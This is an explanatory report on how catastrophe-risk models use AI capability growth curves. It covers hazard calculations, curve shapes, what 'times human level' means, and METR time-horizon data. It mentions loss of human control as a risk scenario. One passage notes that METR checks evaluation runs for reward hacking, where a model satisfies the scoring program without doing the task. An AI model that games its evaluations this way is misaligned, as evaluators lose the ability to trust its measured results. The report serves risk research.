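# Calibrating AI capability growth curves for catastrophe scenarios, 2025 to 2035

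## What a capability curve does in a catastrophe model

A catastrophe scenario model estimates how likely large-scale harm from artificial intelligence (AI) is, or describes how it would unfold, under stated assumptions. One of its inputs is a capability curve, a function that gives the capability of the strongest AI systems at each date, in a stated unit. Most of these harms, such as an AI-assisted epidemic or a loss of human control over AI systems, require a certain level of capability. The chance that one of them happens before 2036 therefore depends on when AI systems reach that level and how long the world is then exposed to them.

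In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) trace the method to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, whose analysts split a reactor accident into smaller events, estimated the probability of each and combined them into an estimate for the whole accident. They also doubt that the method carries over to AI unchanged, because engineers can list most of the ways a reactor fails, but nobody can do that for a general-purpose AI system.

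### From capability to harm

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) divides risk modeling into scenario building, which lays out the causal steps from a source of harm to the harm itself, and risk estimation, which assigns them a likelihood and a severity. Chin (2025) gives a simple example in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*: the source of harm is a model with biological or chemical weapons capabilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin counts a harm as catastrophic if it causes around several million deaths or severely disrupts the global order. Other modellers use different thresholds, which affects the curve because a different harm usually requires a different level of capability.

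Capability is only the first link in such a chain. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, quote a simple formula from earlier work:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given that it exists) × P(harm, given misuse)

The capability curve gives the first factor as a function of the date. The other two depend on how widely people deploy the systems, who wants to abuse them and what safeguards are in place. Murray and colleagues use a finer breakdown for cyberattacks: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. In an invented example, 100 groups that each make two attempts a year, with a success rate of 1 in 10,000, produce 0.02 successful attacks a year. If AI doubles the number of groups and triples the success rate, the figure rises sixfold,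 to 0.12.

The same capability curve can therefore be consistent with very different amounts of harm. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) treats capability, adoption and security as separate uncertainties, and two of its five scenarios share a trajectory in which AI progress slows. In "Slow Burn", adoption stays limited and security measures contain most harms, while in "Open Frontier", adoption is significant and similar measures struggle to contain them. A model that estimates risk from the capability curve alone would give both scenarios the same risk because it omits adoption and security.

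### Why the date matters

Modellers usually express danger as a hazard, the chance per year that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose the hazard is zero until AI crosses some threshold and 1% a year from then on. If AI crosses at the start of 2028, the world is exposed for eight years by the end of 2035, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 7.7%. If it crosses at the start of 2033, the world is exposed for three years, and the probability is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3.0%. For hazards this small, the probability is roughly the hazard multiplied by the years of exposure, so each year of error in the crossing date changes the probability by about one percentage point.

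Safeguards can matter as much as dates. Halve the hazard to 0.5% and the early crossing gives 3.9%, not far from the late one.

One published estimate has roughly this stepped form. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity about the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert gave 0.3% as a baseline and 1.5% if large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, reached several stated capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. To turn these annual rates into a ten-year probability, this report assumes they stay constant from 2026 to 2035. The probability of at least one such epidemic in that period is then 11.9% if AI reaches the capabilities at the start of 2028, 6.4% if it reaches them at the start of 2033, and 3.0% if it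 never does. The annual rates are expert opinions, which can change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their figures for 2028 after they saw the results of a laboratory trial.

A single step is a simplification. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) splits the hazard into two parts. State hazard is the danger from systems of a given capability existing, and it grows with every month spent at that level. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet, and it grows with every unit of capability gained. Accumulated safety research reduces the total. In the paper's example, a year of research multiplies the hazard at every later level by about 0.36.

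State hazard depends on the time spent at each capability level, as in the calculation above, while step hazard depends only on how far capability climbs. A fast and a slow curve that reach the same level in 2035 therefore carry the same step hazard, apart from the effect of the extra safety research that the slower one leaves time for. Once dangerous systems exist, delay adds months of exposure but also gives researchers time to learn more about making those systems safe. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), whether delay reduces the risk depends on which effect is larger.

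In models of this kind, the upper end of the curve can account for most of the risk. The baseline in *Agreements Have a Clock* has a 75% probability of catastrophe, and three quarters of the hazard falls in the second half of the capability range, which AI crosses in three months at full speed. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses the same 75% and takes it from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the number is not a finding. Still, a modeller who accepts roughly this distribution of hazard should worry more about the top of the curve than about next year's value.

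### Three shapes of growth

Builders of capability curves mostly choose among three shapes.

An exponential curve grows by the same factor over equal periods. A capability that starts at 1 and doubles every year becomes 2, then 4, then 8.

A logistic curve, or sigmoid, grows almost exponentially at first and then levels off towards a ceiling. The ratio of current capability to the capability still remaining below the ceiling grows by a constant factor each year. If the ceiling is 100, capability starts at 1 and the ratio doubles each year, then the ratio goes from 1/99 to 2/99, 4/99 and 8/99, and capability goes from 1 to 1.98, 3.88 and 7.48.

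In superexponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 5% less time than the one before, the next two take 11.4 and 10.8 months, and capability reaches 2, 4 and 8 times its starting level after 12, 23.4 and 34.2 months. This particular formula reaches infinity after 20 years, which no real quantity does, so anyone who uses such a curve also has to specify where the growth stops.

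| Years from start | Logistic (ceiling 100) | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.98 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.88 | 4 | 4.15 |
| 3 | 7.48 | 8 | 8.99 |
| 6 | 39 | 64 | 124 |
| 10 | 91 | 1,024 | about 11,700 |

After three years the curves are at 7.5, 8 and 9, a spread smaller than the error of most capability measurements. After ten they differ by a factor of more than 100. If the dangerous threshold is 200, the superexponential curve crosses it after 6.5 years, the exponential curve crosses it after 7.6, and the logistic curve never does. With the 1% hazard from before, the probability of catastrophe by the end of year ten is 3.5% for the superexponential curve, 2.3% for the exponential and zero for the logistic, and the first three years of data could hardly help in choosing between them.

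The research non-profit METR measures time horizons, the length of task (in skilled-human working time) that an AI completes at a stated success rate, and found that they grow exponentially. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's figures for 15 leading models and got an inflection point, where growth begins to slow, of 6 June 2025. Their curve had a much smaller squared error than METR's, 27 against 340, but they concede that the comparison is unfair because they fitted the horizons directly and METR fitted their logarithms. They also fitted a second model that multiplies two logistic curves, one for base models and one for the later training that teaches models to reason step by step. Its forecasts stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flatten. They say the data alone cannot rule out either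 continued exponential growth or a slowdown.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog essay, responds that growth must flatten eventually but need not do so when an analyst looks. It compares the logistic forecast to solar power projections that repeatedly showed a levelling-off while deployment kept growing at the same rate. Later data partly support the essay. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's series up to its last entry in May 2026 and still describe the growth as exponential. This is evidence against a bend in June 2025, but it hardly tests the two-part version, which leaves the exponential only after the series ends.

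### What drives the curve

When fitting a curve to the data can't determine its shape, modellers also have to use what they know about the causes of the growth. AI progress has four main inputs. Training compute is the computing power developers use to fit a model to data. Algorithmic efficiency is how much a method achieves with a given amount of compute. Research labour is the work of the people, and now also the AI systems, who devise better methods. Experiments test which methods work, and they also need computing power, so research competes with training for the same chips.

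Training compute is the easiest of the four to count. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the compute used to train leading models has more than quadrupled every year since 2010.

Effective compute combines the first two inputs. It is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, because a method that is twice as efficient gets the same result from half as many chips. Research labour and experiments contribute indirectly, by raising efficiency. If physical compute grows fourfold in a year and efficiency doubles (the doubling is for illustration only), effective compute grows eightfold, or three doublings. If spending on chips slows and physical compute only doubles while efficiency still doubles, effective compute grows fourfold, or two doublings. If capability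 rises by a fixed amount with each doubling, its growth falls by a third.

That last "if" is a major assumption, and it rests on scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to improve predictably with more compute, data and parameters (the numbers in which a model stores what it has learned). Hobbs and colleagues stress that these laws are regularities in past data with only partial theoretical support. Effective compute, as used here, excludes the computing power a finished model uses while working on a task, which can also raise its performance.

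### Two paths, and the order of work

Capability paths divide more cleanly by their inputs than by the shapes of their curves. On a steady-scaling path, capability keeps growing at about its measured rate, or more slowly as growth in inputs slows, with no growing feedback from AI to AI research. The curve may be exponential, or logistic if chips or data run short. On an accelerated path, AI speeds up AI research enough to raise the growth rate. The curve is superexponential for a while and may flatten later. A superexponential fit does not prove feedback, however, because faster spending on chips or a quirk of the unit of measurement can also shorten doubling times.

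*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives an example of acceleration, a takeoff that lasts 18 months at full speed. The takeoff begins with the Automated Coder, the AI Futures Project's milestone for an AI that can replace a leading developer's whole coding staff, and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

When the curve is this steep, a mistake about where the dangerous threshold lies changes the arrival date only slightly. If the true threshold is eight times higher than the modeller thought, AI reaches it three years later than expected with yearly doublings, but only six months later with doublings every two months. When the acceleration starts matters most on the accelerated path.

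Official scenario work makes a similar distinction. Hobbs and colleagues separate "Progress Continues", in which AI in 2030 does many professional tasks that take a person a month, from "Progress Accelerates", in which it matches or surpasses people at cognitive work generally. They add two slower scenarios, a slowdown and a stall, which this report treats as low variants of steady scaling. They judged the evidence available up to October 2025 too thin to discount any of the four, and assigned no probabilities. The Government Office for Science doesn't assign likelihoods to its scenarios either. Omitting them is reasonable for testing policies against a range of futures, but a model that has to produce one probability of catastrophe needs a weight for each scenario.

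The modeller first chooses a unit, because the curve's apparent shape depends on it. Nguyen and Fithian estimate that a tenfold rise in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so a steady exponential in minutes may not be steady in difficulty. The modeller then fits a trend to measurements such as time horizons or the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, and corrects the trend for the gap between test tasks and real work. Both paths start from this corrected trend. The modeller weights them using one of several methods for combining scenarios with probabilities. The last step is to test how much the probability of catastrophe changes by varying the doubling time, the threshold and the start of any acceleration one at a time.

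## What "2 to 5 times human level" can mean

A catastrophe scenario might put AI at "2 to 5 times human level" by a certain year. The phrase names no unit, and the same AI system can be below 2 or far above 5 depending on which quantity the modeller compares.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

An ordinal scale gives only an order, as the placings in a race show who beat whom but not by how much. On an interval scale, equal differences are equal amounts, but the zero is arbitrary. Celsius is an interval scale. The rise from 10 to 20 degrees equals the rise from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because Celsius puts its zero at the freezing point of water. A ratio scale also has a true zero, meaning none of the quantity, as with length, money or temperature in kelvins. In kelvins, 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are about 283 and 293, so the second is 3.5% hotter.

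"Five times human" is a ratio, so it needs a ratio scale, one whose zero is not arbitrary. Suppose a person scores 10 on a test and an AI scores 50. If the test's designers had set zero 100 points lower, the same performances would score 110 and 150, and the AI would be about 1.4 times human instead of 5.

Dividing one model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by another's gives a meaningless number, because the scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the index, first gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 2.7, then a score of 150 after resetting the scale.

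### The argument that no measure will do

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and argues that there is no good y-axis for plotting AI capability. In his view, no existing measure reaches even an interval scale, which would be enough to tell a large advance from a small one.

He splits the reasoning from a score to a capability into two steps: from the score to the thing tested, and from the thing tested to what people care about. We can infer who is better even if each step relies on a loose relationship. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but we can't conclude that they are 50% better. We can infer how much better someone is only if both relationships are nearly exact, as they are between a 100-metre time and how fast someone runs.

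The Epoch index calculates capability from benchmark scores with this formula:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If α is 1, a model that scores 50% has a capability equal to the benchmark's difficulty. Going from 27% to 50% takes one unit of capability, and going from 50% to 88% takes two.

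Those distances come from the choice of σ, which the data barely test. Lewis points out that Epoch's own paper compared the logistic function with a straight-line one and got nearly the same fit (R² of 0.864 and 0.868). He concedes that swapping the function wouldn't change the overall results much. He worries more about the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape, because without it the data determine only the order of the models.

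Time horizons are less of an improvement than they first appear, even though minutes have a true zero. Lewis shows that the logarithm of a model's horizon rises almost linearly with the share of METR's tasks that it completes, with the horizon doubling about every 6 percentage points. The exponential growth in minutes and the steady growth in score therefore describe the same data. Lewis suggests that the exponential comes from people rather than from AI, because the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them.

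Treating minutes as a direct measure of capability also has odd consequences. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, has one of 719 minutes. That single update, a gain of 426 minutes, would count as a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

The argument also affects the evidence for acceleration. The Epoch index and METR's horizons both speed up in 2024, and modellers may treat each as confirmation of the other. Lewis suspects that changes in the tests caused both speed-ups. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and METR's collection joins a set of very short tasks to a set of longer ones near the point where its trend steepens. He calls this far from conclusive, since sharper tests are also compatible with a real speed-up. But the two measures might share an error,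 so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Replies, and what a catastrophe model needs

Many of the replies concede the main point. In the comments on *General capability* at the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader wrote that basically everyone who works on these metrics agrees with it. Another was fairly sure that the Epoch index and time horizons express the same thing in different units, so that a straight line in one is an exponential in the other. On LessWrong, another discussion site where *General capability* was posted, a reader similarly suggested that the lines come out straight if you take the logarithm of the horizon. This explains why the two graphs look so different but, as Lewis answered, it doesn't show which of them is proportional to capability.

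A more substantial reply came from another LessWrong commenter, who noted that the Epoch index correlates with METR's horizons at 0.85, much as different intelligence tests correlate in people. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* likewise reports that a single general dimension dominates the scores on 39 benchmarks. These findings support the idea that some models are more capable than others across tasks, but they don't establish how much more capable. The Epoch index correlates at about 0.97 with the models' rank order on it, so two measures can correlate highly even if they space the models very differently.

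The most useful reply for a modeller came from a Forum reader, who pointed out that even temperature was hard to measure. Two kinds of thermometer can be calibrated to agree at two points and still differ everywhere else. Scientists and engineers deal with this by listing the outcomes they need to predict and the quantities they can measure, then building a model that connects the two and checking it continually. For AI, that means asking narrower questions, such as how likely a system is to help a terrorist produce a virus, and Lewis concludes by recommending much the same.

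A model with a danger threshold needs little more than a ranking of capability levels. If AI becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 40 hours, it reaches that threshold on the same day whether the modeller plots hours or their logarithm. The spacing of the scale still matters in two ways. To extrapolate, the modeller has to choose the scale on which the trend is a straight line. And step hazard, the danger that grows with each unit of capability gained, has no definite size until the modeller fixes the unit. The threshold also needs a justification. Lewis warns that extrapolating a trend to a threshold only postpones the question of whether the measure matters, because the argument then depends on why 40 hours, rather than 4 or 400, should be dangerous.

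Revenue is another candidate. It has a true zero, and Lewis considers economic measures the least bad summary of AI's progress. One Forum commenter also liked revenue, but noted that if its trend continued, Anthropic would be earning as much as the rest of the world economy in about three years. Another drawback for catastrophe models is that customers mostly don't pay for the capabilities that make AI dangerous.

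### Seven translations

Lizka (2026) argues in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* that arithmetic on scores has no real meaning unless the scores have natural units. Several readings of "times human level" have such units. The table shows what 2 and 5 would mean in each, with the gap scale last because it needs a longer explanation.

| Translation | Unit | "2" | "5" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working speed | a skilled person's time divided by the AI's time on the same task | a year's work in 6 months | a year's work in 10 weeks |
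| Number of copies | workers of human quality in parallel | 2 workers | 5 workers |
| Labour multiplier | research labour with AI divided by labour without it | AI does half of the tasks | AI does 80% of the tasks |
| Progress multiplier | rate of AI improvement with AI's help divided by the rate without it | a year's progress in 6 months | a year's progress in 10 weeks |
| Time-horizon multiple | the AI's time horizon divided by a reference horizon | 1 doubling | 2.3 doublings |
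| Rating or percentile | odds of beating a person, or share of people beaten | wins 67% of contests | wins 83% of contests |
| Gap scale | the best human's lead over the median professional | 1 such gap above the best human | 4 such gaps above the best human |

Working speed is easy to understand but applies only to tasks that the AI can already do. A developer can also increase it by using more chips, without making the AI more capable. The speed multiple also depends heavily on who the AI is compared with. METR found that its engineers completed maintenance tasks from its own codebase about ten times as fast as the people it uses to set baseline times. On those tasks, an AI five times as fast as the baseline group would be only about half as fast as the engineers.

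The number of copies depends on how many chips somebody is willing to run, and 5 copies is very few for software. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes an earlier milestone of the group's, the superhuman coder, which matches what a leading AI developer's coding staff would produce if every coder were as good as the best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies. Speed and copies alone multiply the labour by 900. But extra copies don't necessarily raise the quality of the best idea; a thousand average physicists working together in 1915 might not have found general relativity.

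In the simplest model of a labour multiplier, AI takes over a fraction f of a research team's tasks and the people spend all their time on the rest, which gives the team 1/(1 − f) times as much labour. An AI can therefore provide a multiplier of 5 by matching people at 80% of the tasks, even if it is no better than a person at any task and very bad at the other 20%.

The progress multiplier is usually far smaller than the labour multiplier, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Its main fault as a translation of "2 to 5 times human level" is that it measures how fast capability grows, not how high it is. Two developers could both have a multiplier of 2 with systems years apart in ability. The multiplier is also easy to misread. The AI Futures Project found that its earlier model relied on an implicit assumption that permanently doubling research uplift would permanently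 double the growth rate of software efficiency, even though further improvements get harder to find. Forecasters who write "twice as fast" should therefore specify whether research effort or the resulting progress has doubled.

A multiple of time horizon is too weak a reading of "2 to 5 times human level". Reaching 2 to 5 times a given horizon takes 1 to 2.3 doublings (log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3), which is 4 to 9 months of ordinary progress at the recent doubling time of about four months that the AI Futures Project gives. Opus 4.6's horizon was 2.5 times that of Opus 4.5. If "human level" means the horizon of METR's human baseliners, about 1.5 hours according to Lewis, then Opus 4.6 is already at 8 times human level. Lewis doesn't think this makes such models "10x software engineers", and a scenario in which "5 times human level" transforms the world can't be using this definition either.

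Ratings such as those in chess do contain a ratio scale. They rest on the Bradley-Terry model, in which a player with twice the strength of another has twice the odds of beating any given opponent. An AI with five times a person's strength would win five out of six contests against that person and be rated about 280 Elo points higher. The best chess programs never lose to people, so by this measure they would be infinitely many times better. The odds also depend on the contest. Lewis imagines that Alice is 10% more productive than Bob and both apply for jobs. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will nearly always choose Alice, while one who can only detect differences of 50% will choose almost at random.

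Percentiles work well up to the top of the human range but can't measure anything beyond it. The median professional is at the 50th percentile, so twice that is the 100th, and five times that would be the 250th, which doesn't exist. The blog post *AI Capabilities Forecasts* combines percentiles with the share of tasks. Its "replacement level" AI is better than more than 90% of people at more than 90% of tasks, and its top tier surpasses everyone at everything. "2 to 5 times human level" would have to fall within that top tier, which has no further divisions.

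### The gap scale

The gap scale measures AI against the distance between two kinds of people:

gap score = (AI − median professional) / (best human − median professional)

On the gap score, the median professional is at 0 and the best human is at 1. If the median professional scores 100 on some test, the best human 140 and an AI 220, the AI's gap score is 120/40, or 3. Shifting the test's zero or changing the size of its points doesn't change the gap score, because it is a ratio of differences. The gap score therefore needs an interval scale but no true zero. A score of 3 means that the AI's lead over the median professional is three times the best human's lead, not that the AI is three times as capable as the best human.

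The scale follows from the AI Futures Project's definition of artificial superintelligence. In nearly every kind of cognitive work, such an AI has to lead the best humans by a gap "2x greater" than their own lead over the median professional. The best humans are at 1, and a lead of two further gaps puts superintelligence at 3. (This takes "2x greater" to mean twice as large. Someone who took it to mean three times as large would get 4.)

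The definition of superintelligence requires a lead of two gaps over the best humans. An AI at 2 leads them by one gap and an AI at 5 by four, so "2 to 5 times human level" on this scale runs from a system that falls short of superintelligence to one well beyond it. A catastrophe model could reasonably treat the two ends as separate scenarios.

The same group defines a Superintelligent AI Researcher in the same way, but uses the median and top researchers at a leading AI project as the reference points. A 3 on this scale isn't interchangeable with a 3 on the general scale, because the median researcher at such a project is not a median professional. An earlier milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, can fully automate AI research and make human researchers obsolete. Despite its name, it is only at 1 in research taste (skill at choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results),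 because it matches the top human researcher.

The gap scale cannot avoid Lewis's objection, because it requires equal gaps to represent equal amounts. Suppose the median professional completes 0.1 tasks an hour and the best human completes 1, at equal quality. A modeller who measures gaps in tasks per hour adds 0.9 for each gap, while one who uses the logarithm of that rate multiplies the rate by 10 for each gap.

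| Gap score | Tasks per hour, if gaps add | Tasks per hour, if gaps multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (median professional) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 (best human) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 10 |
| 3 (superintelligence) | 2.8 | 100 |
| 5 | 4.6 | 10,000 |

Superintelligence is either 2.8 or 100 times as fast as the best human, depending on the meaning of "gap". The size of the gap also depends on the size of the comparison group. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 professionals is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the median and the best of a million about 4.9, so the gap is about 50% larger in the second group.

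Some of this is tolerable, because Lewis accepts that people can compare gaps of very different sizes even without a proper scale. For example, the United States is much closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is. Expert judges might agree that an AI leads the best human by more than the best human leads an ordinary professional, which puts it above 2, but they would have far more trouble telling a 3 from a 4.

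### Uneven ability

A single number also hides differences between fields. The general dimension in Epoch's data comes from comparing AI models with one another, and people may not differ along the same dimension. Lewis thinks that the AI and human dimensions correlate poorly, and that this is why AI can beat experts at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy. The *ADELE technical blog* describes a method that instead profiles a model on 18 dimensions of ability.

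A hypothetical system might have a gap score of 5 in software, 2 in troubleshooting virology experiments, 1.5 in persuasion and 0.3 in handling laboratory equipment. Its average score is 2.2, which is wrong for almost every use. For a cyberattack that needs only software skill, the relevant score is 5. If the AI has to carry out every step of an attack with a virus, its weakest necessary skill limits it to 0.3. If a trained accomplice does the laboratory work, the limit rises to 2. The biorisk survey described earlier avoided this problem by specifying the skill, which was matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

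The definition of superintelligence requires a system to lead at virtually all cognitive tasks, so this system does not qualify, however capable it is in software. Its scores on different tasks also may not rise together. In the LessWrong discussion, one reader saw no improvement in AI writing beyond grammar and vocabulary. Another thought that the largest models wrote a little better while the smaller ones had stayed level or got worse, and blamed the developers' focus on code and maths. These are only impressions, but they are a reason to draw a separate curve for each capability a scenario needs.

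### How to state the unit

"AI will be 2 to 5 times human level by 2030" is badly specified because it leaves out the field, the people in the comparison and the quantity being multiplied. Under the readings above, it could describe a system that already exists, a team whose AI does half of its work, or something well past superintelligence, and no observation in 2030 could show that it was wrong.

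The gap scale is the best of the seven translations for levels above the human range, provided that the modeller ties it to a countable result in one field. Speed, copies and the two multipliers are better as separate inputs, because they affect how much an AI gets done and how fast the curve rises. A well-specified claim would read like this:

> At the end of 2030, the strongest AI system has a gap score of 2 in finding security flaws in unfamiliar software. The score is based on the logarithm of the number of confirmed serious flaws found in a week. Among 200 professional testers, the median tester scores 0 and the best scores 1. Each tester works alone, as does a single copy of the AI, and all have the same tools. Running the AI for the week costs no more than a tester's weekly pay.

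If the median tester finds one flaw a week and the best finds eight, each gap of that size multiplies the weekly count by eight. A score of 2 then means 64 flaws a week, 3 means 512 and 5 means 32,768. Someone who wrote "5" but meant a few hundred flaws a week can see that the score should have been below 3.

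## Which measured trend to fit

To set the curve's growth rate, a modeller has to fit a trend to measurements of successive AI models, usually from one of two public series, METR's time horizons or the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Read carefully, both imply that the time horizon has recently doubled roughly every four months. With a bad choice of models or starting date, much the same data can give a doubling time anywhere from two months to more than six.

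### How METR gets a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method and reported that the time a task takes human experts strongly predicts whether an AI will complete it. Time Horizon 1.1, the version METR used for most of 2026, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program scores each result.

METR first pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do each task as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people need 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is 60. Nguyen and Fithian report that a task typically gets about four human attempts, and that METR used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that had no valid timing.

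The AI then attempts the same tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each model gets six independent runs per task, and reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the scoring program without doing the work. The time the AI takes isn't counted, so a two-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI can work alone.

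Next, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person t minutes, α is higher for more capable models, and β measures how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which the right-hand side is zero, so log₂ t = α/β. At 80% success the left-hand side is log 4, or about 1.39, so log₂ t = (α − 1.39)/β.

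For an invented model with α = 5.5 and β = 0.7, the 50% horizon is 2^7.86, or 232 minutes, and the 80% horizon is 2^5.88, or 59 minutes. On the same curve, the model has a 94% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 19% chance of completing a 16-hour one.

The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons depends only on β, and it can be large. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80% on METR's older set of tasks, a gap of 3.4 doublings. METR finds very similar trends at both success rates, so either series can be used to estimate the doubling time. But if a danger threshold requires 80% reliability, using the 50% series puts the crossing date more than a year too early at a four-month doubling time.

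A model with a 50% horizon of two hours tends to complete some two-hour tasks every time and fail others every time. When OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, it always completed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across models. When a model repeated a task, its runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Six runs at one task therefore provide much less information than one run at each of six tasks, and running the AI more often can't make up for a shortage of long tasks.

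### The series and its doubling times

METR's first series, from March 2025, showed that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR re-estimated 14 models on the larger set of tasks. The table gives METR's doubling times in days, with 95% intervals where METR published them. The last column converts the new figures into growth per year.

| Models released | Old tasks (170) | New tasks (228) | Growth per year, new tasks |
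|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 | 17-fold |

The new estimate since 2019 still uses the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not test again.

Much of the difference between the middle two columns comes from the change in tasks. Between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released 21 months later, the horizon rose from 8.5 to 138 minutes on the old tasks (4.0 doublings, one every 5.2 months) and from 3.6 to 214 minutes on the new ones (5.9 doublings, one every 3.6 months). METR thinks it probably drew the new tasks from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and regards the larger set as an improvement overall.

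In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fit's coefficients from becoming extreme. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Opus 4.5's fell from 320 minutes in the January table to the 293 minutes quoted earlier. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so at a four-month doubling time it delays the date a trend reaches a given horizon by a little over a month. The doubling times in the table predate the correction, and the shorter ones are probably a few per cent too low.

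A bigger problem by early 2026 was that METR had few tasks left that models failed. It needs these, as well as tasks that models complete, to estimate a model's horizon. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, and that METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. When it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

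METR published its next results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks with far longer estimated human times. It also reports that some capabilities kept growing exponentially while models did worse on work that needs judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months, or 110 days. Because Faisal's figures are secondhand, they are safer as a check on other estimates than as inputs.

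Even a rough value for Astra can test the January doubling times on a model that METR had not seen when it fitted them. Opus 4.5 came out in late November 2025 with a horizon of 293 minutes, and Astra followed about 283 days later, in early September 2026. A doubling time of 196 days predicts a horizon of 13 hours for Astra, 131 days predicts 22 hours, and 89 days predicts 45 hours. Astra's rough value is a work week, or about 40 hours. The long-run doubling time of 196 days is therefore much too slow for this period, unless METR's new tasks inflate horizons about threefold compared with the old ones.

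We can't tell from the test how much faster the recent rate is. Reaching 40 hours requires a doubling every 93 days starting from Opus 4.5, but every 121 days starting from Opus 4.6, which had 12 hours in February. Both rates are guesses based on two points each.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a forecast that was too low because it stayed close to the long-run trend. In January 2026, her median forecast for the best time horizon at the end of the year was about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. The long-run trend alone would have given somewhat less than 20 hours. Opus 4.6 reached half her median within weeks, and Astra's time horizon of a work week is at about her 80th percentile.

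### Whether growth sped up after 2024

The usual claim, made in *METR time horizons now 10x year*, is that horizons now grow about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. That is a doubling every 110 days, the same as the 3.6 months reported in November. The post predicts slower growth once reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, takes up a large share of computing power.

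METR's intervals give the claim moderate support. On the old tasks, the interval for models since 2023 overlaps widely with the interval for the whole series. On the new tasks, the interval for models since 2023 ends at 161 days, just below the whole-series interval on the old tasks, which starts at 162. METR's table has no interval for the 89-day figure, which covers the shortest window and so has the least data.

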